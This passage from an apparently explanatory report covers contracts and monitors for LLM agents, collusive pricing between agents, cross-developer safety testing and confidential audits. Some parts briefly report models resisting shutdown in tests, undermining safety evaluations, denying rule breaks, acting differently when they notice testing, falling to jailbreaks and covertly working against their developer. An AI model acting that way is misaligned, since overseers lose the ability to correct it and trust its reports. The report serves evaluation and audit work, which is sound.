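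Several teams proposed contracts of this kind in 2026. *Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool an agent uses and can require a certain order, for example that an agent look up a reservation before cancelling it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers time, money and computing resources, and ensures that an agent can't delegate a larger budget than it has. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds signed, versioned policies and a signed receipt for each check, which a company could show to a trading partner. An A2A agent card is not a substitute for any of these because such declarations were not designed for enforcement, as Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out.

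Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, is the most useful of these proposals for settling disputes, because it separates a failed assumption from a broken guarantee. It turns each contract into a monitor, a simple state machine that tracks the agent's actions. If the assumption has permanently failed, the monitor records that. If the assumption may still hold and the agent has irreversibly broken its guarantee, the monitor records a breach. Otherwise the contract stays active. For example, if the shop's agent guarantees that it will send a tracking number after dispatch, the contract stays active while the number is outstanding, and the monitor records a breach if the session ends without it.

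Xiao and colleagues report results on four benchmarks that are competitive with those of language-model judges, with a small fraction of the delay. They describe their work as a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents. Each company would also see only its own agent's tool calls, so the app firm couldn't run the shop's half of the monitor.

In Bhardwaj's framework, a contract lists conditions for starting, rules about the agent's state and actions, and ways to recover from a breach. Some rules are hard, such as never revealing personal data, and some are soft, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent satisfies the contract to the standard (p, δ, k) if each of two conditions holds with probability at least p: it breaks no hard rule during the session, and it recovers within k steps whenever the share of soft rules it follows falls below 1 − δ.

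Bhardwaj tested this in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents under contract followed the hard rules 88–100% of the time, and the monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely". That comparison is weak because, as the follow-up acknowledges, the agents without contracts had never seen the rules and had no way to report a breach. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also judged the answers. The framework's software found every breach in 200 further scenarios, 50 of which concerned a chain of three agents that process loans. But these scenarios were scripted records with no live models, so they tested only the software.

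No independent team seems to have replicated these results. The follow-up has the same lead author and repeats the single-agent figures without measuring them again.

The framework also sets conditions for joining two contracts. The first agent's output must satisfy the second's starting conditions, even after the first agent has repaired a mistake, and the first agent's rules must not allow anything that the second's forbid. If the shop's agent may keep customer records for a year and the app firm's rules limit this to a month, the contracts can't be joined. The companies have to compare their rules to find such a conflict, so they must disclose more than the two pricing shops did.

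### Terms, assumptions and patterns that are hard to check

A program can't check a promise to "bargain fairly" until someone defines what that means. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes the practical approach of checking specific properties of individual messages while agents that use A2A and MCP negotiate. A shop could promise that its agent will honour every offer until it expires and never raise the price after the buyer accepts. These promises are worthwhile, but an agent can keep both and still deceive the buyer by inventing a rival.

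A definition can also be too narrow, because many different deals are fair. The contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore accept any result from a class of valid ones, which can include declining to decide or referring the matter to a person. Someone still has to define that class. The companies could have a language model judge each exchange, but its errors would accumulate like the agents' own. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of fair exchanges would flag at least one exchange in about 39% of fair negotiations that last 50 exchanges.

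Assumptions cause a different problem, because a contract allows the agent to do anything once its assumption has failed. A company could exploit this by assuming a lot, for example that no message from the other side is ambiguous. Its agent would rarely break such a contract, but the contract would guarantee very little.

Test scores can hide the weakness. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the share of runs in which the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumption fails in 80% of test runs and the agent breaks its guarantee in 10% of the rest, it scores 98%, even though it keeps the guarantee only 90% of the time when the assumption holds. Companies should report that second rate, along with how often the assumption held.

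An agent also needs a second contract for when the first stops applying. If bot 2's price leaves the agreed range, bot 1 could freeze its own price and alert a person. This fallback should assume as little as possible about the other agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists several open problems, including how to make contracts weaken gracefully as conditions change. Another is the extension to several agents, which the paper calls "the most important unfinished business in LLM agent runtime assurance".

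Some breaches show up only across many deals. Suppose the shop promises to offer the same terms whichever model a buyer's agent runs on, but charges users of developer A's model $5 more on average. If prices normally have a standard deviation of $40, no single sale would look suspicious. A tester would need about 1,000 sales to each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A monitor that starts afresh with each session would never find it, and the shop may be the only party with enough records. Bhardwaj's monitor also compares an agent's recent actions with a reference session, which can reveal that the agent has changed but not that it was already biased in the reference session.

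### Contracts that permit price-fixing

The pricing contract guarantees that prices settle, but not that they settle at a competitive level. Suppose both shops list the laptop at $750, and competition would bring it down to $600. Each bot responds to a price change by moving its own price 95% as far. The factors multiply to about 0.90, so the system is stable and both shops comply with their contracts. If shop 2 cuts its price by $10, shop 1 quickly cuts its own by $9.50, so shop 2 has as little reason to cut as the German petrol stations did.

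The contract can even hinder competition. If the two factors multiply to less than 1, at least one of them is below 1, so the contract prevents at least one shop from fully matching its rival's price cuts. A better contract would limit only price rises, which would still prevent an upward spiral but let both shops undercut each other freely. However, competitors who tell each other how their bots will respond to price changes may make collusion easier, and a competition authority might object to the exchange itself.

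Contract theory can expose the gap if somebody states what the pair as a whole should do. Let S be the set of histories in which customers pay a competitive price. The contracts protect customers if

G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ S

Here they don't, because the history in which both shops stay at $750 satisfies both guarantees and lies outside S. But neither shop has much reason to write S into its contract, and an outsider may not know the shops' costs well enough to define it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists collusion among the patterns that cannot be reduced to the properties of individual agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that contracts with individual agents are not enough for some groups of people and agents. A marketplace could add a rule covering both laptop shops, such as a limit on how long both prices may stay high after the wholesale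 price falls, but it would have to check the two shops' prices together.

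## Joint tests, shared sandboxes and audits across developers

Checking two shops' prices together requires running both shops' agents at once or watching them trade. AI companies and governments often call their safety tests "joint", but they use the word for three different arrangements, and agents from different developers interact in only one of them.

In cross-testing, developer A runs its own tests on developer B's model. In parallel testing, several organisations run the same test separately, or one organisation repeats it at several companies. In a joint evaluation, agents from several developers run together under agreed conditions. Cross-testing and parallel testing can show how a model behaves alone, with scripted partners or with copies of itself. Only a joint evaluation fills the off-diagonal cells in the matrix of harm rates, such as h(A,B).

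### The record so far

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, which OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that the companies relaxed some safety filters to see the most worrying things the models might do. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour.

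*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models and that the other three cooperated with misuse more often. In OpenAI's tests, Claude models were the best at putting safety rules above a user's requests and matched o3's perfect record of keeping a password secret, but they did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (Technology Magazine, *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*). Mint reports that Anthropic's models were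 also more likely to deny having broken a rule.

A second company's tests can reveal faults that the first company didn't think to look for. Anthropic said, in a passage VentureBeat quotes, that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. A rival's test might have exposed the agents that quote prices without naming the currency, for example. But no GPT agent bargained with a Claude agent on behalf of a different customer, so the exchange produced no results for pairs of models from different developers. Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

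In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. Under a legally binding agreement, each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that paying developers use, without keeping the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese news item, adds that the talks were held earlier that year and that the draft excluded unreleased models.

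It is unclear whether the agreement went ahead. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing, as did Mint. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quoted coverage on The AI Daily Brief that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". This account is third-hand, but it fits The Information's headline, so the deal probably lapsed. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI had said a week earlier that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. However, companies can do so without running their agents together.

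Government AI institutes have mainly done parallel testing. In November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B. In 2025, a larger group tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises help testers learn whether the same method gives them the same results, which they would need to know before running a joint evaluation.

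METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied the same assessment to several companies in parallel for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR unusually deep access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Six METR staff now have office space, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI named METR and three other assessors. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors can't read the company's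 internal Slack messages and that some may talk freely only to OpenAI-approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the original promise.

Even full employee access to one company would not produce a joint evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks, which include looking for models that covertly work against their developer and checking OpenAI's monitoring. None of these tasks involves another company's agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) connects its programme to the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors, but companies can fulfil that pledge through audits that each examine only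 one company. METR is better placed than most to run a joint evaluation because it now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI.

### How many runs a joint evaluation needs

Suppose 30 agent configurations are in common use, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. They form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 mixed pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 mixed triples. If a pair's true harm rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5% when p is 0.001, so

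n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

This is the exact form of the 3/n rule used earlier. Testing all 435 pairs at about 3,000 runs each takes about 1.3 million runs. This total depends heavily on how rare a harm the testers want to rule out.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs per pair or triple | All 435 pairs | All 4,060 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 15,660 | 146,160 |
| 1% | 300 | 130,500 | 1.2 million |
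| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.3 million | 12.2 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 130.5 million | 1.2 billion |

These totals are probably too low. The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so if every pair had a true rate of exactly 0.1%, about 22 of the 435 would still pass. To be 95% confident that no such pair passes, the testers would need about 9,100 clean runs per pair, or almost 4 million in total. Testing each configuration as both buyer and seller would double that total.

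The cost could still be manageable. In Lee's simulated markets, output from each company's cheapest model cost about 16 cents per run. At that price, 1.3 million runs would cost a little over $200,000, not counting input. Stronger models on longer tasks would cost far more. MAMUBench, Paliskara and colleagues' set of 74 scenarios for agents with different users, gives a better idea of a realistic workload. At the default of 20 runs per scenario, testing one team takes 1,480 runs, and testing 435 mixed teams would take about 644,000. Some of the benchmark's clinic scenarios have more than 50 agents per run.

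Testers also need a way to decide whether each run was clean. A program can check the price of a laptop, but it takes a person or another model to judge whether an agent deceived its counterparty. If the judge recognises only a share s of harmful runs and passes all n runs as clean, testers can put the true rate of harmful runs below about 3/(sn). With a judge that recognises 60% of harmful runs, they need 5,000 runs to reach the bound that 3,000 would give with a judge that misses none.

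### Ways to reduce the load

The least demanding first step is to screen every pair for large effects. Thirty-six runs per pair would very probably reveal a harm that occurs in 8% of runs, and covering all 435 pairs would take 15,660 runs. Testers could then do 3,000 runs for each of the 20 pairs that handle the most sales. The total would be about 76,000 runs, roughly 6% of the full programme, but rare harms in the other pairs would remain hidden.

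Random sampling needs even fewer runs to estimate the market's average safety. If testers draw pairs as often as they occur in real trade, 3,000 clean runs put the overall harm rate below about 0.1%. But an average can hide one very bad pair. Suppose all 435 pairs are equally common, one fails in 20% of its sales and the others never fail. The average rate is only 0.046%, and all 3,000 runs would be clean about a quarter of the time. Screening every pair 36 times would almost certainly catch the bad one.

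Testers can also put several agents into each run. Thirty configurations can be divided into 31 overlapping groups of five or six so that each pair appears together in exactly one group. At 3,000 runs per group, that takes 93,000 runs instead of 1.3 million. This method works only if every agent interacts with every other agent in its group and the additional agents neither cause nor prevent failures. Keppo and colleagues' pricing results suggest that the second assumption is unsafe, since the number of sellers changed the outcome. The groups also include only 560 of the 4,060 possible triples.

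The same idea, which software testers call pairwise coverage, helps with the agents' settings. Suppose a sale has six settings: the buyer's model, the seller's model, each side's instructions, the price range and the delivery terms. If each has five options, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 can include every pair of options from different settings. The "deadline" misunderstanding depended on one option in each side's instructions, so at least one of the 25 would include that pair. If the misunderstanding caused harm only with certain delivery terms, the harm would depend on three settings and the 25 might miss it. Covering every set of three options from different settings takes at least 125 combinations. Each combination would still need many runs to rule out a rare failure.

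### A joint test from start to finish

The companies first freeze what they will test, including the model version, instructions, tools and any stored memory. They can keep the instructions private by giving the host of the test a hash instead of the text, which would reveal any later change. Each company should keep the frozen version available after the test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result in a later test comes from an update or from chance.

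Next, they agree on roles and stakes. Developer A's agent should both buy and sell, since who opens a conversation can change the result. Some scenarios should set the two principals' interests against each other, and the companies should define harm before the first run. They also need a rule for technical faults. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, the software retired any agent that sent five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of 120 runs with teams of GPT-5.6-terra agents that could not message one another, and in 36 of those runs, calls from patients went unanswered. One company might blame the agent for that, and another might blame the test software.

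The host then runs the same scenarios with two copies of A, two copies of B and one of each, in random order and with fresh memories. The unmixed runs are necessary for calculating the interaction effect I. In the earlier example, the mixed harm rate was 8% and both self-play rates were 1%. With 300 sales in each of the three cells, the 95% margin of error on I is

1.96 × √[0.08 × 0.92 / 300 + (0.01 × 0.99 / 300 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 300) / 4] ≈ 3.2 percentage points

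An effect of 7 points would be clear, but the companies would need about ten times as many runs to detect an effect of 1 point. The host should also record each side's gains and losses separately.

Companies need to agree on disclosure in advance. For its risk report, METR gave each company a private report, let the company approve which confidential information could appear, and then published. If two companies could each veto results about their pair of models, either could suppress an embarrassing result. They would do better to commit to publishing each pair's harm rate before they know what it is, and to limit redactions to matters such as customer data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another useful condition, that an evaluator may explain publicly what limited its work.

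An update to one of the 30 configurations affects 29 mixed pairs. Retesting them fully takes 87,000 runs, while a quick screen takes 1,044. If every configuration changed once a month, full retests would require 2.6 million runs a month, twice as many as the original programme. Companies would probably have to screen after each update and save full tests for major releases.

### Why companies hesitate

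Terms of service can hinder joint tests even when a model is sold to the public. AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train a competing model, and their security teams may close an account that appears to be attacking the system. A signed agreement could permit the tests. But the proposed OpenAI–Anthropic deal bans keeping data, which would cause problems in a joint evaluation because every transcript contains both companies' outputs. If both companies deleted the transcripts, nobody could recheck the results. A neutral host could keep the transcripts instead.

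Ehsan worries about trade secrets. A rival that probes a model learns where its safeguards fail, and it could use the outputs to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). Distillation is less of a concern for models already on sale, because a rival can buy the same outputs. Revealing weaknesses in the safeguards is more serious, especially if the companies relax their filters as they did in 2025. The tester's methods can also leak. Once developer B has seen developer A's scenarios, it can train its model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. The host can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing any that it publishes.

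Competition law matters because the companies that know most about these tests are rivals. Mint notes that the proposed agreement could attract regulators' attention. In a joint test of pricing agents, for example, each company could learn how the other's agent responds to a price cut. Ehsan adds that two leading companies could certify each other and make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. A host could give each company only its own detailed results and publish the combined rates, but newcomers would still have to pay for testing. A new agent in this market would have to be tested in 30 pairings before its first sale, which would be harder for a small company to afford than for OpenAI.

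Companies also have little reason to go first. The company that pays for a test may end up with a written record of a risk, which could be used against it in court if it releases the model anyway, while everyone whose agents interact with that model benefits from the warning. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. That is probably too strong for tests of released models, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests voluntarily in 2025, but more convincing for a programme of a million runs.

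### Shared sandboxes

A shared sandbox is a closed copy of a market where several companies' agents deal with each other using test money and invented customers. A marketplace operator or a government institute could host it, so that no developer would have to hand its agent to a rival. Protecting model weights during the test is a separate problem. Testers could safely try attacks, price wars and sudden shortages, and repeat each one until they had enough runs.

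Results from the sandbox may not hold outside it. The invented customers behave as the host expects, and companies may submit more cautious agents than they sell. Models may also notice that they are being tested, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier work that this awareness affects their behaviour. Sandboxes are also not always closed, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "sandbox" more broadly. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The paper classifies these economies by whether they arise on their own or by design, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside them can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. A fully permeable economy that arises on its own is just agents taking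 part in the existing economy, and the researchers think current trends lead there.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because the agents have to buy real things for real people. They suggest partial insulation, for example through a separate currency for agents. Suppose a marketplace's agents trade in credits, and the operator exchanges at most $50,000 of credits for dollars each day. Runaway prices could make the credits worthless, but the exchange would still pay out no more than $50,000 a day. The limit would not prevent other kinds of harm, such as a leaked address or a late laptop delivery.

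Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single participant controls how permeable the barrier around an economy is. If one large shop accepts dollars directly from agents, trade can bypass the credits. More practically, they suggest varying the separation by sector, so that agents in high-risk fields first go through a sealed sandbox and agents in low-risk fields may not have to. That would give testers time to run the most valuable joint evaluations. But the proposal is a framework for designing markets and doesn't provide evidence that a separate currency would contain a failure between language-model agents.

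### Audits of live traffic

An ecosystem audit examines real dealings between different companies' agents. An auditor could draw laptop sales at random from a marketplace, collect both sides' logs and check whether each customer received what the agents had agreed on. Because these are real sales, the audit covers the private instructions, later updates and unknown partners that pre-release tests miss. The study of German petrol stations was close to such an audit, although it relied on published prices rather than the companies' own records.

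Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If 0.1% of sales go wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. An auditor can find more by starting with complaints, but a shopper who pays an extra $20 because of an invented rival buyer may never know she has reason to complain.

Identifying a cause is also harder in an audit than in an experiment. Mixed pairs might have more failed sales because their customers buy more complicated products. Mistakes about which model an agent runs on distort the comparison further. Suppose there are equal numbers of mixed and unmixed pairs, and mixed pairs fail 8% of the time and unmixed pairs 1%. If the auditor misclassifies 10% of each group, the measured rates become 7.3% and 1.7%, and the gap shrinks from 7 percentage points to 5.6. An audit can reveal suspicious pairs, and a joint evaluation can then test whether the combination itself causes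 the failures.

The volume of records may be the biggest difficulty. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said good methods for overseeing groups of agents were lacking. All the attacking agents belonged to one company, which had invited the investigators in.

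With two companies, the auditor would first have to match their records. Explaining the late laptop, for example, would require both companies' logs, and each company will want to keep its customers' data and its agent's instructions from the other.

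## Auditing several developers' models without exposing them

Matching two companies' records of a late laptop is one case of a more general problem, in which several parties want an answer that depends on all their secrets without showing those secrets to one another. Suppose developer A holds weights θ_A, developer B holds weights θ_B, and an auditor holds a set of tests T. They want

y = f(θ_A, θ_B, T)

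where f is a program they have all agreed on. For example, f could run the laptop sale 300 times in each pairing and return the harm rates h(A,A), h(A,B) and h(B,B). Each party should learn y and nothing more about the others' secrets than y implies. Each should also be able to check that y really came from f and from the promised models and tests. The shop's private instructions could be a further secret input, so the audit could cover configurations that a developer can't test by renting a rival's model.

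The auditor could rent both models and run the sales over the internet, but each developer's servers would then receive the auditor's scenarios and the other model's messages. The auditor also couldn't measure either model's activations. Three technical methods could avoid these problems.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives from them a signing key, which it uses for attestation (the signed software hash described earlier). Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt all of the enclave's memory.

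An enclave hides data from the machine's operator, but the software inside could still send developer B's weights to developer A, so all the parties need to know what that software does. If its source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild the file and compare its hash with the one the chip signed.

Enclaves slow a model down only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with untuned standard software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1–7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters. The last two sources come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology, though their results are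 close to the H100 figure.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead is highest when a model handles short inputs and few requests at once, as when two agents take turns sending short messages. An auditor could avoid this by running many sales at the same time. But in NVIDIA's tests with shorter inputs, throughput fell more with 128 simultaneous requests (7.5%) than with four (2.0%).

### Secure multi-party computation

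Secure multi-party computation needs no special chip. It splits each secret number into random-looking shares, each of which reveals nothing by itself, and gives them to different computers. Suppose one of A's weights is 7, and two computers keep only the last two digits of every sum. If one receives 83 and the other 24, the shares add up to 107, and keeping the last two digits gives 07, the original weight.

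To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplying secrets x and w takes more work. The computers start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They reveal d = x − a and e = w − b, which look random, and use them to compute shares of

xw = de + db + ea + c

A language model needs billions of multiplications for each token, and the computers have to keep exchanging data throughout. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects published running times. One system took about five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, and another took about eight. At five minutes per token, a sale with 500 tokens of messages would take about 42 hours, and 900 sales run one after another would take more than four years. LLaMA-7B is also far smaller than today's leading models.

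Faster methods are appearing. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time for a small model by about a quarter compared with the best earlier system of its type. But it assumes that both computers follow the rules, and it reveals the model's shape. If two developers each ran one of the computers, either could corrupt the result by breaking the rules.

Homomorphic encryption, a related method, lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers. With *MOAI* (2026), the small language model BERT took 2.36 minutes per input of up to 128 tokens on a GPU, even when the time was averaged over 256 inputs.

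### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a result is correct without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves that those weights produce a certain score on certain tests. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the tests, the score and the model's architecture are public, while the weights and activations stay secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) adds a check that the model later served to customers has the same weights.

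These proofs normally come from one party that holds all the secrets, but in a joint test no developer holds them all. The developers could divide the work. Developer A would prove that its committed model wrote each of its agent's messages in response to the conversation so far, and developer B would do the same for its agent. They would also have to fix the random numbers that the models use to choose words. The auditor could then check both sets of proofs and score the conversation.

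Both developers would see the auditor's scenarios, so the auditor couldn't safely reuse them. But the developers commit to their weights first, so they couldn't retrain their models to pass this audit.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than its enclave-based method. Proving a random sample of the sales might be enough. If A had faked its side of 10% of the sales, checking 30 would expose at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

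| Method | What stays hidden | What the parties can check | What they have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Weights, tests and activations | Which software ran, and on which inputs | The chip maker and the hardware | 1–8% of throughput when well configured |
| Multi-party computation | Weights and tests, but often not the model's shape | Little, unless the protocol detects cheating | That the computers' owners don't pool their shares | Minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |
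| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and activations, but not the tests | That the committed weights produced the result | The underlying cryptography | Orders of magnitude slower than an enclave |

Only enclaves are currently fast enough to run hundreds of negotiations between large models.

### A two-developer audit, step by step

Schnabl et al. and Trask et al. each describe an enclave procedure for one developer and one auditor. With two developers, such a procedure could work as follows.

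A, B and the auditor first publish hashes of the frozen weights and tests. They then agree on the code that will run the sales, score them and release the results. A's own code for running its model may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues would let A black out parts of it, provided a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. Functions that can send data over a network would not be approved.

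One party rents the machine and starts the enclave, but its only special power is to switch the machine off. Each party sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing this number, the hash of the software and a public key created inside the enclave. The random number shows that the report is new. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

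The developers and the auditor wait until these checks are done, then encrypt their files with the enclave's public key and upload them. The software inside the enclave decrypts the files and checks them against the published hashes. If B has uploaded a different version of its model, the audit stops.

The two models run in separate sandboxes inside the enclave, so A's code can't read B's weights. The agents' messages pass between the sandboxes, and the software clears both agents' memories after each sale. At the end, a filter releases only the outputs that all three parties approved, such as the three harm rates. The chip signs a record that ties them to their sources:

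(hash of θ_A, hash of θ_B, hash of T, hash of f, y)

The parties publish this record, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key. If A later serves its model from an enclave, customers can check that it is the version in the record.

### Looking inside both models

An enclave that holds both sets of weights can also combine measurements from inside the two models. In the earlier mix-up, B's agents use "dollars" to mean US dollars, while A's interpret it as Australian dollars. A separate probe for each model, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, could estimate which currency the model is representing. Each model might look consistent when measured alone, and the fault would appear only when the software compared the two estimates.

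Suppose 24 of the 300 mixed sales go wrong, and the probes disagree in 20 of those 24 but in only 6 of the other 276. The enclave could release just these two disagreement rates, 83% and 2%, which would point to a currency mismatch as the cause without revealing any activations or messages. To test this, the software could alter the activations of A's model so that it interprets prices as US dollars, then repeat the sales. If the share that went wrong fell from 8% to about 1%, the mismatch would very probably be the cause.

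The two networks organise their activations differently, so the software can't compare them number by number. Each developer would have to train a probe that converts its own model's activations to a shared scale, such as the probability that a price is in US dollars. B could cheat by supplying a probe that always gives the same answer, so the auditor should test the probes on some conversations in which the currency is obvious.

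### What the result could still reveal

An enclave can't hide what follows from the published result. Suppose the parties publish h(A,B) and the interaction effect I, but keep h(B,B) secret. Developer A knows its own rate, h(A,A), so it can calculate

h(B,B) = 2 × [h(A,B) − I] − h(A,A)

The figures used earlier give 2 × (8% − 7%) − 1% = 1%. B should therefore treat h(B,B) as public before it approves the release.

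The harm rates that leave the enclave contain far too little information to reveal a model's weights. A rate based on 300 sales has 301 possible values, so three rates contain at most 25 bits of information, while a large model's weights take up trillions of bits. But a dishonest auditor could design tests whose harm rate depended on a particular secret, such as whether the shop's agent may go below $550, and learn a little more from each audit. The parties can guard against this by limiting the number of audits.

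Comparing two results can also expose a single sale. If the auditor publishes the number of failures in 300 sales and then in the same 300 plus one more, the difference shows whether the extra sale failed. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 sales to each count would obscure that outcome, and would typically shift a harm rate by only about half a percentage point.

Full transcripts would reveal far more, so giving each developer only the records of its own agent's failures would be safer, though even those may include the other agent's messages.

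### What has been built

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their enclave had no GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expected a version with GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference, but more recent measurements suggest it could cost much less than that.

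In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public dataset in place of the institute's tests. The whole process, including preparation and approval, took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took 71 seconds. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this pilot didn't protect either organisation's actual secrets.

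In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two pilots in which its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model answered secret prompts in an enclave on a single H100. One set of prompts came from the industry group MLCommons, and the nonprofit AVERI ran that evaluation. The other set came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

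The protection had gaps, which Trask and colleagues disclose. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so nobody outside the company could check all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system from its source, and a Google service verified the attestation. Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and part of the proof that the cloud was working properly. Developer B would have good reason to reject that arrangement if its own weights were in the machine.

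Companies also sell confidential inference, which uses enclaves to protect customers' prompts and developers' weights during ordinary use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service of this kind and a technical approach that Anthropic has published. NVIDIA says its chips can protect both sides when businesses use Gemini. These services provide much of the technology for a joint audit, but they don't let a third party test two companies' models together.

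None of these projects ran models from two frontier developers in the same audit, and there seems to be no public report of anyone else doing so.

### Broken chips, large models and hidden tests

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing patterns in encrypted memory or interrupting the machine at chosen moments. The attestation report includes firmware versions, so the parties can refuse a machine with a known flaw, but undisclosed flaws remain a risk. If an attacker falsifies the result, the parties can repeat the audit, but a developer can't take back stolen weights. Developers may therefore want to begin with older models.

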